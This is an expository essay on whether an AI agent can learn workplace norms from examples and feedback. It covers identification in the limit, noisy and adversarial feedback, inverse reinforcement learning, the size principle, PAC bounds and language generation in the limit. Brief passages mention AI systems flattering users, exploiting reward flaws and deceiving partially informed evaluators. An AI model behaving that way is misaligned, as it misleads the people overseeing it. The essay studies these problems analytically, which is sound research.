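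The problem gets worse if the number of errors can keep growing. Li and colleagues prove that any two norms are confusable if the error allowance grows without limit, however slowly. Even an allowance of log log n is enough, though with base-2 logarithms it permits only four errors in the first million pairs. The adversary almost always shows the same pair, which is correct under both norms. Whenever the allowance rises by one, the adversary instead shows the next pair from a correct stream for one of the norms, alternating between the two. It eventually shows every pair from both streams, and neither norm ever has more errors than the allowance permits.

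This adversary relies on stalling, so the learner's success depends on how much the correct pairs reveal. If exactly one act is forbidden, the learner can succeed even with infinitely many false pairs, as long as the number of different permitted acts seen so far in correct pairs eventually stays at least two higher than the number of false pairs so far.

Errors also do less harm if the learner doesn't have to name the norm. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that only have to keep producing new permitted acts. They can do this for every countable class of infinite norms exactly when the share of bad examples goes to zero. But one false example can still delay success. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that for some classes a fixed number of correct examples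 is always enough, but no such number exists once one example may be false.

### Random errors are easier

If the manager answers incorrectly 10% of the time, a million answers contain about 100,000 errors, far more than the number that defeats every learner above. But if the errors are random and independent, with nobody choosing where they fall, the agent can ask the same question repeatedly and go with the majority answer. With five answers, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time, and with eleven, about 0.03%.

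Repeating the question doesn't work if the manager wrongly believes that company policy excludes furniture. The agent can ask eleven times and get the same wrong answer each time. To correct for errors like this, the agent needs to know something about how the manager makes mistakes.

### What demonstrations leave open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward function from a person's behavior. It often assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose acts with higher long-run value more often. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out what unlimited demonstrations would reveal under this assumption. Two reward functions r and r′ lead to the same behavior exactly when

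r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

for some function Φ that assigns a number to each situation. Here s is the current situation, a is the act, s′ is the next situation, β is the discount factor and E is the average over what might happen next. These are the same shifts of reward between steps that comparisons of complete trajectories leave open.

For example, let β be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 when the office has toner and 0 when it has run out. The reward for ordering toner when there is none then falls by 9. Later rewards make up for this, so the manager's behavior stays the same. But suppose the supplier starts delivering only half the time. Later rewards would then make up for a reduction of only 4.5 on average, while the learned reward function still subtracts 9. An agent that uses it undervalues ordering, and may leave the office without toner when the manager would have ordered some.

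*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, attributes the gap to the fact that choices, like comparisons, reveal only differences in value, which leaves one number per situation unknown. Researchers often supply this number by assuming the reward of one act in each situation, for instance that doing nothing is worth zero. Kang describes this as a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. The survey calls it "far from innocuous," because a wrong value can spoil predictions about new circumstances even if the model fits past behavior perfectly. Kang's description seems adequate for an agent that will work only in the office where it learned, but the survey's warning applies once the supplier changes.

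Observing people in more than one environment can replace the assumption. The survey reports that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics is enough to identify the reward function up to a constant. In the toner example, once deliveries became unreliable, the manager would order more often than the reward function with the 9 subtracted predicts, which would show that this function is wrong. Observing experts who plan over different lengths of time can also reveal their rewards and discount factors.

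These results depend on having the right model of how people choose. Behavioral research suggests that people discount *hyperbolically*, so a short delay matters a lot to them if it starts now but much less if it starts in a year. Such a person may plan to order toner next week and then put it off again. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behavior of such people generally doesn't reveal enough to find the policy that is best for them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far behavior can depart from each standard model before the inferred rewards become wrong. To apply its results, we would need to know how the person's behavior departs from the model.

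### Separating what people want from how they err

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an agent can't learn a person's goals and errors together from behavior. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behavior and includes all the person's biases. The pair fits the observed behavior π if p(R) = π.

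Suppose the manager always buys brand-name toner for $90, although a $50 generic cartridge works equally well. Many explanations fit.

| What the manager wants | How the manager chooses |
|---|---|
| To save money | Sensibly, but with too much trust in familiar brands |
| To do exactly what the manager does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| To waste money | By the exact reverse of the first planner |

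Any reward function fits any behavior, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behavior. Seeing the manager in other situations doesn't necessarily help. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the first and last explanations in the table predict the same choices in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation of the manager's behavior does little to rule out wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given the simplest explanation, whatever it is, a short extra program can compute the behavior by applying the planner to the reward, and another can turn that behavior into "the manager wants to do exactly this." This empty explanation is therefore almost as simple as the simplest one. Reversing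 both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so "wants to waste money" is about as simple as "wants to save money."

They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the empty ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include facts like these. This part of the argument is only a conjecture, but the reversed explanation is a serious problem even without it. An agent that relies only on behavior and simplicity has little reason to help the manager save money rather than waste it.

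The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code, but they would already have to know which explanation is right.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay about the result, points out that if two theories make identical predictions, evidence never changes their relative probability. This is harmless if we only want to predict what the manager will buy. But an agent that acts on the manager's behalf has to choose between the theories, and its choice will depend on the probabilities it started with.

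### What could settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and these judgments often match, so people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a minimal set that would let a machine infer the rest.

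Sometimes a suitable assumption is easy to find. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server simply wants to win the game. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, how they think the direction of a serve affects their chances can be inferred from their choices. Few office managers have such a clear goal. If the agent assumes that the manager is noisily rational, it will treat ten years of buying overpriced toner as strong evidence that the manager values the brand highly.

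Another option is to use several kinds of feedback. The manager might say, "I'd rather have saved the money." Speech is behavior too, so in principle the manager could want to waste money and lie about it. But it is much easier to accept that people usually tell the truth about simple cases than to accept a complete theory of their biases. A few reliable verdicts would be enough to reject the reversed explanation.

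More comparisons may not help, because people may misjudge what they are comparing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies people who see only part of what an AI system does. In some of its examples, a learner that knows what people see and how they form beliefs can recover the reward up to a constant. In another, the feedback is so ambiguous that the learner could mistake the worst act for the best. Combining sources narrows the possibilities only if the learner has the right model of the errors in each source. If one model is wrong, the combined evidence may rule out the truth.

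### How much information can feedback carry?

Even honest people may be unable to express everything they want. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats feedback as a channel with two stages. A person first turns what they really want into an internal judgment, and then turns the judgment into feedback. Some information can be lost at each stage. Let C be the most information that the feedback can carry about the target, and let M be the number of possible targets. If all M targets are equally likely, the expected loss is at least

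(ε + Δ)(1 − (C + log 2) / log M),

or zero if this is negative. Here ε is the most that the right act for a target can lose, and acting for the wrong target adds at least Δ.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible norms, and the loss is 0 for identifying the right one and 1 for identifying a wrong one. If the feedback carries at most three bits of information about the intended norm, the bound is 1 − (3 + 1)/10 = 0.6, so the learner is wrong at least 60% of the time. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't overcome the limit. Cao also suggests that once a system has learned the useful information, further training teaches it the quirks of the feedback. This might help explain why AI systems flatter users or exploit flaws in their reward.

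The bound assumes that the channel's capacity is fixed and that the targets are clearly separated, so an act that suits one does badly on the others. In Cao's model, each training example also has its own target and one feedback signal about it. Asking repeatedly about a single norm is very different, because the answers can be combined. Ten accurate yes-or-no answers, each carrying only one bit, can identify one norm out of 1,024.

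However, repeated questions don't help if the information is lost before the person answers. If the manager has misunderstood the firm's policy and answers every question from that misunderstanding, the answers together can't contain more information about the policy than the manager's understanding does. The bound then applies however many questions the agent asks, with C as the amount of information about the policy in the manager's understanding.

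### When there is no single norm

Feedback can also conflict when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose Ana and Ben both supervise the agent, and Ana permits desk lamps while Ben forbids them. If the agent treats their verdicts as a single set of labels, no norm fits them all, so the version space is empty. If it treats Ben's refusals as errors, the number of errors grows without limit as he keeps answering. If it treats the disagreement as random noise and takes the majority verdict, the result depends on who answers more often.

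Majority voting can even produce a norm that nobody supports. Suppose Ana permits lamps and chairs, Ben permits lamps and desks, and a third manager permits chairs and desks. Each item gets two of three votes, so the agent concludes that it may buy all three, although every manager would forbid one of them.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values don't provide a unique, fixed target for AI systems. People disagree about what the target should be, their behavior gives incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change. Großmann cites results from social choice theory showing that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement for combining people's values, and that standard ways of combining preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency conditions.

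The theory can handle some changes over time because an act includes its situation, so "lamps are permitted until June" is a single norm. Change is harder to handle if the system itself alters what people want, which Großmann calls *performative target shift*. In Gold's game, the adversary chooses the norm before the learner makes its first guess. But if the managers come to accept whatever the agent usually buys, the norm depends partly on the agent's guesses, and different learners may end up with different norms that are each "right."

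One proposal is to align AI systems with principles that come from a fair process instead of with one set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is a real problem, though the new task could still be easier. Ana and Ben may never agree about lamps, but they might agree that the finance director decides, and the agent would then have a single norm to learn.

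### Learning when no feedback is final

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski has proposed an agenda called *learning normativity*, which starts from the idea that no kind of feedback is perfect. Demski's main example is language. Children hear adults make mistakes, and adults know some rules of grammar but can't state them all. Neither the rules, nor usage, nor people's judgments fully define correct English, yet nearly everyone learns it.

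Demski wants a learner that can reinterpret feedback as it learns more about what people mean by it. For example, the learner might take "no more lamps" literally, and later realize that the manager meant "no more lamps this month." But the learner's method for interpreting feedback could also be wrong, so people should be able to correct that method, and the method for learning from those corrections, and so on. They should also be able to criticize how the learner reached an answer, even if the answer looks fine.

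An endless series of separate learners is impossible, so Demski looks for a single learner that can accept corrections at every level. One tentative design uses *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best-scoring portion of a set of options assumed to be fairly safe, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Each quantilizer's output includes the next one's scoring rule, safe options and degree of selectivity. The aim is to find a distribution of outputs that another round would leave unchanged.

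Demski acknowledges that the design doesn't fully achieve its goals. The system turns each piece of feedback into a permanent update, so it can't really reinterpret that feedback later. Harmful programs in the starting distribution could also influence later rounds and then disappear, which would make them hard to correct. Critics have questioned whether people can give good feedback at such abstract levels, and whether a system needs it if it already has a decent idea of what being helpful means.

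In the elimination methods of earlier sections, a single false label can permanently rule out the right norm. Demski's approach avoids this danger, but it also means that no feedback can rule out a wrong norm for certain. Feedback can only make some norms more plausible than others, and the system's conclusions will depend partly on how plausible each norm was assumed to be at the start.

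## Do probability and good priors remove the limit?

A learner that ranks norms by plausibility can use evidence that Gold's learner has to ignore, such as Bob's two million lunches without a salad. Gold's learner has to allow for an adversary, but real data rarely come from one. Vitányi and Chater (2017) observe in *Identification of Probabilities* that negative results about learning often depend on unnatural data streams designed to mislead the learner. People also seem to pick up norms from a few examples. Perhaps the limits in the earlier sections apply only to an unrealistic worst case, and a learner with sensible expectations would avoid them.

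### The size principle

Suppose one norm permits 10 acts, and another permits those 10 and 90 more. The agent sees three examples of permitted acts, all from the first 10. Both norms fit. But if each example is a random draw from the permitted acts, with repeats possible, the narrower norm gives each example a probability of 1/10 and the wider norm gives it 1/100. The ratio for all three is

(1/10)³ / (1/100)³ = 1,000.

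The examples therefore favor the narrower norm by 1,000 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the agent multiplies this ratio by its prior odds, so if it first thought the wider norm 50 times as likely, it now thinks the narrower one 20 times as likely. Psychologists call this the *size principle*: every further example favors the smallest hypothesis that fits by another constant factor.

May (2023) illustrates the principle with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend picks a die at random from a set of dice with six to ten sides, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than 5. Any of the dice could produce this record, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one.

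On Gold's examples-only stream, no example counts against a guess that is too permissive. Here every example does, by an amount that depends on the difference in size between the two norms. If the wider norm permits 1,000 acts and the narrower one permits 999 of them, it takes about 6,900 examples to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 for the narrower norm. The size principle quickly separates "office supplies" from "anything at all," but it is slow to detect a single exception.

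### What people infer from a few violations

Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. Most also think the bystander may not push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez 2018) explains that such judgments seem to follow the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means as worse than equal harm that is a side effect. John Mikhail argues that children could hardly learn to track means, ends and side effects from the instruction they get, so they probably have an innate faculty for it. This is the argument from the *poverty of the moral stimulus*, which Mikhail modeled on Noam Chomsky's argument about grammar. Mikhail calls the resulting knowledge a "moral grammar" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Elements of Moral Cognition*). In learning-theory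 terms, the argument is that children succeed because their norm class is small from the start.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), reply that ordinary statistical learning could produce distinctions of this kind. A blog post, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes the experiments. Participants saw examples of rule violations in which someone's action caused a certain outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to similar acts and outcomes, but not to cases where someone merely failed to prevent the outcome, unless the examples had included omissions.

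The size principle can explain this. If the rule also forbade allowing the outcome, a random sample of violations would probably include some cases of allowing it. Because the examples are violations, the principle favors the smaller prohibition, which is the more permissive norm. An agent that learned this way from a list of forbidden orders would tend to conclude that it may do anything unlike the orders on the list.

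In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants needed only a single violation to infer a rule that prohibits acts but not omissions. Under the size principle, one example is only weak evidence for this narrower rule. If half of all violations of the wider rule were omissions, the example would favor the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned to expect a new rule to be about acts because most rules they know are, and that this expectation acts as a prior. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017) propose a related model, in which learners infer how much weight other people give to abstract principles about whose interests count, and then apply those weights to new situations.

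*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) is the most direct test of the size principle. The researchers showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video highlighted four ribbon wearers, all from one group, and labeled each "against the rule." Participants then judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The table compares their answers with a calculation that treats the four violations as independent random draws and gives the narrow and general rules equal prior probability.

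| Highlighted group's share of the island | Judgments that applied the rule to the other group | Probability of a general rule by the size principle |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

People's answers moved in the predicted direction, but much less than the calculation implies. Partington and colleagues found that both adults and children inferred general rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds took the size of the groups into account, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone. So people seem to use the size principle, along with a strong prior for general rules that the principle doesn't explain.

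These experiments weaken the claim that only an innate moral faculty could explain such distinctions. They don't show where the candidate rules come from, because the participants already understood acts, outcomes, groups and rules. A statistical learner needs a class of candidate norms, just as Gold's learner does.

The learner also learns the norm that people enforce, which may not be the one they ought to enforce. May points out that a child's evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation. Under the size principle, a child who hears that men may vote and women may not will learn exactly that. *Learning social rules* suggests that people improve such rules by asking what purpose a rule serves and whether its restriction serves that purpose. This hardly matters if the agent's target is the manager's current policy. But if the target is what the manager would endorse after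 thinking it over, random samples of current policy come from the wrong norm.

### Identification from random examples

Some classes of norms that no learner can identify from Gold's examples-only stream can be identified when the examples are random. One such class is "at most one act is forbidden." Suppose the agent knows, for each act, a minimum frequency with which it appears if the norm permits it. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, study learners that can compute such a lower bound. If a permitted act makes up at least 1% of the examples, the chance that it is missing from the first 1,000 is at most about 1 in 23,000.

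A hypothetical learner can use this to set a deadline for each act so that, if permitted, act 1 has at most a 1/2 chance of missing its deadline, act 2 a 1/4 chance, act 3 a 1/8 chance, and so on. It guesses that the lowest-numbered overdue act is forbidden, or that nothing is forbidden if no act is overdue. These bounds add up to 1, so on average at most one permitted act ever misses its deadline, and with probability 1 only finitely many do. Each of those acts eventually turns up and is no longer overdue, while a forbidden act stays overdue forever. The learner therefore settles on the right norm with probability 1.

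The patient learner that the adversary defeated earlier worked in much the same way, and failed only because the adversary could time its examples.

But randomness alone isn't enough. In 1988 Dana Angluin proved that if the examples are random but their probabilities can be anything, a learner can identify with probability 1 only the classes it could identify on every examples-only stream. The adversary no longer chooses the order of the examples, but it still chooses how rare each one is. It can make one permitted act so rare that the learner will almost certainly declare it forbidden before seeing it, then make a second act much rarer than the first, and so on without end.

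Angluin's positive result also assumes that the learner has a list of candidate distributions, and that an algorithm can calculate any probability in any of them as precisely as needed. The learner can then identify the right distribution in the limit, and therefore the norm, since the permitted acts are those with a probability above zero. Vitányi and Chater extend the result to some broader sets of distributions.

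In Vitányi and Chater's method, after n examples the learner rejects any candidate whose probability for some act differs from the observed frequency by √(ln n / n) or more. It then guesses the first remaining candidate on its list. This tolerance is about 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 10,000. Suppose one candidate implies that toner is permitted and makes up 5% of approved orders. After 100 orders without toner, that candidate is still within the tolerance, but after 10,000 it isn't. Every wrong candidate eventually falls outside the tolerance because it shrinks to zero, but it shrinks slowly enough that the true distribution eventually stays within it for good.

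With a suitable list, this covers even Gold's example of every finite norm together with an infinite one. But the list can't contain every computable distribution, because no algorithm can list them all. Vitányi and Chater acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper claimed too much, and that other researchers then proved it impossible to identify every computable distribution.

### Solomonoff's bound

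In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. Applied to norms, it gives each computable norm a starting weight of about 2^−K, where K is the norm's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. Simpler norms therefore start with more weight.

Suppose a learner with this prior sees acts one at a time, predicts whether each is permitted, and then sees the correct label. Let p1, p2, …, pn be the probabilities it gave to the labels that turned out to be correct. The true norm predicts every label correctly and has a weight of 2^−K, so

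p1 × p2 × … × pn ≥ 2^−K.

A learner that always predicts the likelier label gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2 whenever it is wrong. After M mistakes, the product of the probabilities it gave the correct labels is at most 2^−M, so M can't exceed K. If the norm has a 500-bit program, the learner makes at most 500 mistakes, however long the learner runs. This is the halving algorithm's argument with unequal starting weights, and it works for any order of acts. Solomonoff's theorem also covers random data, for which the total expected squared error of the predicted probabilities is at most a constant multiple of K.

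No algorithm can compute K in general. Writing a program for the intended norm would give an upper bound on K, but anyone who could do that wouldn't need the learner. After 300 mistakes, nobody can tell from the theorem whether the learner will make 200 more or none. The ideal predictor is also incomputable, although programs can approximate it. For any predictor that a computer can run, some computable norm always gives the opposite of its prediction.

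As with other mistake bounds, we could know K without knowing when the mistakes will happen. The online essay *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* points out that one of them may fall on a pivotal decision. It suggests asking about cases on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, but notes that this works badly if many of them differ from a base rule in only one case. The essay also considers preferring the base rule because it is simpler, but leaves open whether that would work.

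Suppose an agent gives 99% probability to "everything is permitted" and spreads the other 1% evenly over a million norms that each forbid a different act. The agent asks about 1,000 of these acts, and the manager approves them all. This rules out 1,000 of the million norms, so the probability that some act is forbidden falls from 1% to about 0.999%. The agent is still 99% confident that everything is permitted, but almost all of that confidence comes from its prior.

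### Probably approximately correct learning

Another way to use probability is to accept an approximation of the norm. In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner sees randomly drawn acts with correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a hypothesis that misjudges at most a fraction ε of further acts from the same source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this statistical tradition from that of Gold and Putnam.

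For a class of N norms, the proof is short. A norm that misjudges more than a fraction ε of acts has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^m of agreeing with m random labels. The chance that any such norm does so is at most N times as large. This is below δ if

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a million candidate norms, and with ε and δ both at 1%, 1,843 labeled acts are enough. With at least 99% probability, every norm that fits all of them will misjudge at most 1% of acts drawn from the same distribution.

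For infinite classes, the *VC dimension* replaces ln N. It is the largest number of acts that norms in the class can label in every possible way. Spending caps have a VC dimension of 1 because a cap can permit or forbid any single order, but no cap permits a $500 order and forbids a $200 one. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to d/ε, whatever the distribution. If it is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

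Some of the earlier negative results no longer hold under this standard, such as the one for spending caps together with "there is no cap." Suppose approved orders arrive at random and the agent always guesses that the cap is the highest amount so far. After 459 examples, there is a 99% chance that its guess covers at least 99% of future approved orders. If there is no cap, the agent never guesses that, but it still meets the standard.

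The class of norms that consist of a general rule with at most three exceptions has a VC dimension of 3. If the number of exceptions is unlimited, the dimension is infinite, because for any finite set of acts, some norm in the class forbids exactly the acts we choose from that set. Unlimited exceptions are therefore a problem here too, even though a learner that receives a stream of labeled acts can identify this class in the limit.

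The standard also tolerates errors on rare requests, however serious the errors are. Suppose one request in 10,000 is for something disastrous that the norm forbids. A random sample of 1,843 requests has about a 17% chance of including it. An agent that judges every other request correctly but permits this one is 99.99% accurate, and it will permit the disastrous request about 100 times in a million requests.

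### Where the old problems return

All of these results require the true norm, or a close approximation of it, to be in the class. A low prior is a minor obstacle, since nine examples that each favor the true norm by a factor of ten make up for starting odds of a billion to one against it. But no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose an agent considers only the norms "things that get used up" and "anything," while the manager permits anything except furniture. Once the manager approves a printer, which doesn't get used up, the agent is certain that it may order chairs. Examples of permitted orders will never reveal the mistake, though with labeled feedback a refused chair would, because it would leave no norm in the version space.

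The size principle also depends on how the examples were chosen. The three acts favored the norm with 10 permitted acts by 1,000 to 1. But if the manager picked the same three acts before considering whether they were permitted, and then approved them all, both norms predict the approvals with certainty and the ratio is 1 to 1. Lopez notes in a reply to a reader that the inference relies on the learner expecting examples to be random and representative.

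People seem to adjust to what a teacher is trying to convey. In the experiments in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who learned prohibitions tended to infer that everything else was permitted, while those who learned permissions tended to infer that everything else was forbidden. Those who learned one prohibition and one permission leaned toward treating other acts as permitted, though less so if an act could do harm. An agent can safely draw such conclusions only if it is right about what its teacher meant to leave unsaid.

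Examples are often selective even when nobody chooses them deliberately. Suppose the manager forbids all furniture orders, but the accounts department flags only those over $500. If half of forbidden furniture orders cost less than that, and the agent treats the flagged orders as a random sample of violations, ten of them favor "no furniture over $500" over "no furniture" by 1,024 to 1. Each additional flagged order makes the agent more confident in the wrong conclusion that cheap chairs are allowed.

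Examples can be representative only of the situations they were drawn from. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* stresses that the usual guarantees fail if later cases come from a different distribution. A small shift can raise the error rate only by a limited amount. For example, if no situation becomes more than five times as common as it was in training, an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 5%. No such limit applies to situations that never came up in training, and the agent may be wrong about all of them.

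Vitányi and Chater describe a similar problem when each item can depend on earlier ones. An endless run of a's is typical both of a process that always produces a and of one that produces a fixed number of a's and then has a 50% chance of switching to b's forever. Their learner can settle on a process that fits the whole sequence and still be unable to predict reliably what happens when a switch is possible.

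The ordering agent's end-of-year rule works the same way. Orders arrive in date order, so through December 31 "any order under $100" and "any order under $100 until the end of the year" give every approval the same probability. The size principle therefore doesn't favor either rule, and the agent's belief about January depends entirely on its prior.

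## Can a system act permissibly without knowing the norm?

An agent can do something a norm permits without knowing the whole norm. If it can't tell whether its ordering rule expires at the end of the year, it can still place a permitted order in November. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, turned this observation into a formal goal. The learner sees an examples-only stream, as in Gold's game, but after each example it produces an act instead of naming a norm. It achieves *generation in the limit* if, from some step on, every act it produces is permitted and hasn't yet appeared in the stream. It gets no feedback on whether its acts were permitted. Every norm in the class must permit infinitely many acts, or the learner could run out of new ones.

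Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm can act permissibly, without knowing the norm, for every countable class of infinite norms, including the classes that no learner can identify.

Acting permissibly without knowing the norm is easy when the possible norms are all the spending caps plus "there is no cap". No method can identify every norm in this class from examples, but an agent that never exceeds the highest amount approved so far never does anything forbidden. (Each cap permits infinitely many orders, because the same order on another day is a different act.) The agent chooses from the *closure* of the examples, which is the set of acts that every norm in the version space permits.

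For a finite class, the closure is all the learner needs after a fixed number of examples. For any group of norms in the class, the number of acts that all of them permit is either finite or infinite. Let m be the largest finite number that any group gives. After m + 1 different examples, the norms that still fit have at least m + 1 permitted acts in common, so they must have infinitely many. But no fixed number of examples guarantees identification, even with two norms. An agent that has seen only weekday orders can't tell whether the norm is "any order" or "weekday orders only," but it can keep ordering on weekdays.

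With infinitely many norms, the closure may contain nothing new. For example, if at most one act is forbidden, any act that hasn't appeared yet could be the forbidden one. Generation is still easy, because the learner can produce acts with higher and higher numbers and will eventually pass the forbidden one. The same method works for a general rule with any finite list of exceptions, even though no learner can identify this class from examples, even with a thousand guesses at each step.

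### Acting from the narrowest norm in a chain

The general algorithm has to work without such tricks. A natural first attempt is identification by enumeration, in which the learner acts on the first norm on its list that fits the examples. Without labels, this fails if a wider norm comes before the intended one.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner builds a chain instead. It goes down the list, skips the norms that don't fit, and adds to the chain each remaining norm that lies entirely within every earlier norm that fits. Each norm in the chain is therefore at least as narrow as the one before it, and the learner chooses its actions from the last one.

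Suppose the list begins with these five norms, and the third is the intended one:

1. any order
2. weekday orders
3. orders under $100
4. orders under $100 for paper
5. orders under $100 for things that get used up

The full algorithm considers only the first t norms at step t, but here the agent considers all five from the start.

| Step | Order shown | Norms that still fit | Chain | Agent acts from |
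|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper, $40, Monday | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | Weekday orders |
| 2 | Paper, $60, Saturday | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | Paper under $100 |
| 3 | Toner, $90, Thursday | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | Used-up things under $100 |

After step 1, the agent might order a $900 chair on a Tuesday, which the intended norm forbids. From step 2 on, everything it orders is permitted, although it hasn't yet acted on the intended norm. If the manager then approves a lamp, that rules out norm 5, and the agent acts on norm 3. With a longer list, it might find an even narrower norm.

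To prove that this always works, let the intended norm be at place z on the list. Some of the z − 1 norms before it may forbid an act that it permits, and each of those drops out when that act appears. The earlier norms that remain all contain the intended norm, so from then on the intended norm belongs to the chain. Every norm after it in the chain is narrower or equal, so acting from the last one is safe, even though the learner never finds out which norm in the chain is the intended one.

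There may be no algorithm for checking whether one infinite norm lies within another, so the final version of the method compares norms only on the first m acts and lets m grow. It only needs to compute whether a given norm on the list permits a given act.

But the guarantee is only about the limit. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) considers general rules with any finite list of exceptions and shows that, for any deadline, the exceptions can include everything the learner produces before it, so the learner could be wrong a million times in a row and still count as successful. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, improve on this somewhat with a learner that needs a number of different examples that depends on the norm but not on the order of the examples. That number can be impractically large. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026),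 in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, find that generation is infeasible even for norms that finite automata can express.

### How much of the norm the learner uses

An agent that follows this method may use very little of its freedom. Kleinberg and Mullainathan described their learner as acting from increasingly "thin" parts of what is permitted, and they left open whether a better learner could avoid this.

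Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) largely settle the question in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*. In their model, the learner's output at each step is the set of all acts it is prepared to do. The learner has *exact breadth* if, from some step on, this set contains exactly the permitted acts that haven't appeared yet. The paper proves that a learner can achieve exact breadth for a countable class if and only if the class is identifiable from examples.

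One direction is simple, since a learner that has identified the norm can use every act it permits. For the other direction, suppose that some norm N has no tell-tale set. The adversary picks a norm strictly narrower than N that permits every act shown so far, and shows acts from it until the learner's set matches it exactly. The adversary then shows another act that N permits and switches to a new norm narrower than N. If the learner never matches one of these narrower norms, it fails on that norm. If it matches all of them in turn, the stream belongs to N, and the learner has left out permitted acts infinitely often.

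A weaker standard lets the learner leave out finitely many permitted acts. Tell-tale sets can then be weaker too. A narrower norm may permit the whole set, as long as it lacks only finitely many of the wider norm's acts. The class "at most one act is forbidden" meets this condition. The agent can be prepared to do everything except the lowest-numbered act that hasn't appeared yet. If act 4 is forbidden, it eventually avoids only act 4. If nothing is forbidden, it always avoids one act needlessly, and it keeps changing which one. (If the agent must eventually stop changing its set, the weaker standard becomes as hard as identification again.)

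General rules with any finite list of individual exceptions also meet the condition. General rules fail it if the list of possible reasons for an exception is open-ended and each reason covers infinitely many acts. Adding a reason that hasn't come up yet then gives a narrower norm, which forbids infinitely many acts that the original permits. A learner that eventually stays within the norm must therefore, for some norm in the class, keep excluding infinitely many permitted acts. Spending caps have the same problem. If the firm has no cap but the manager's approvals rise slowly, a careful agent always excludes every order larger than the ones it has seen.

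The trade-off remains when the examples are random. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), shows that if breadth doesn't matter, the chance that a trained system can produce something invalid falls exponentially with the number of examples. If the system must also cover everything valid and the class isn't identifiable, no learner can make the chance of failure go to zero for every distribution. The impossibility result assumed that an algorithm can check whether the system could produce a given output. This assumption holds for systems that write text piece by piece, such as language models, and the later paper removed it.

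In machine learning, the two ways to fail are called *hallucination*, meaning plausible but false output, and *mode collapse*, meaning output with too little variety. A language model that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it is useless because its output never varies. With labelled data, a learner can avoid both failures for every countable class, because it can identify the norm.

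### Judging another system's conduct

The firm could let the agent act broadly and have an auditor check its conduct, instead of keeping that conduct narrow. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study such an auditor in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The auditor sees an examples-only stream for the intended norm and can ask whether the system would do any particular act. After each example, it judges whether everything the system would do is permitted. It succeeds if all its verdicts are right from some step on.

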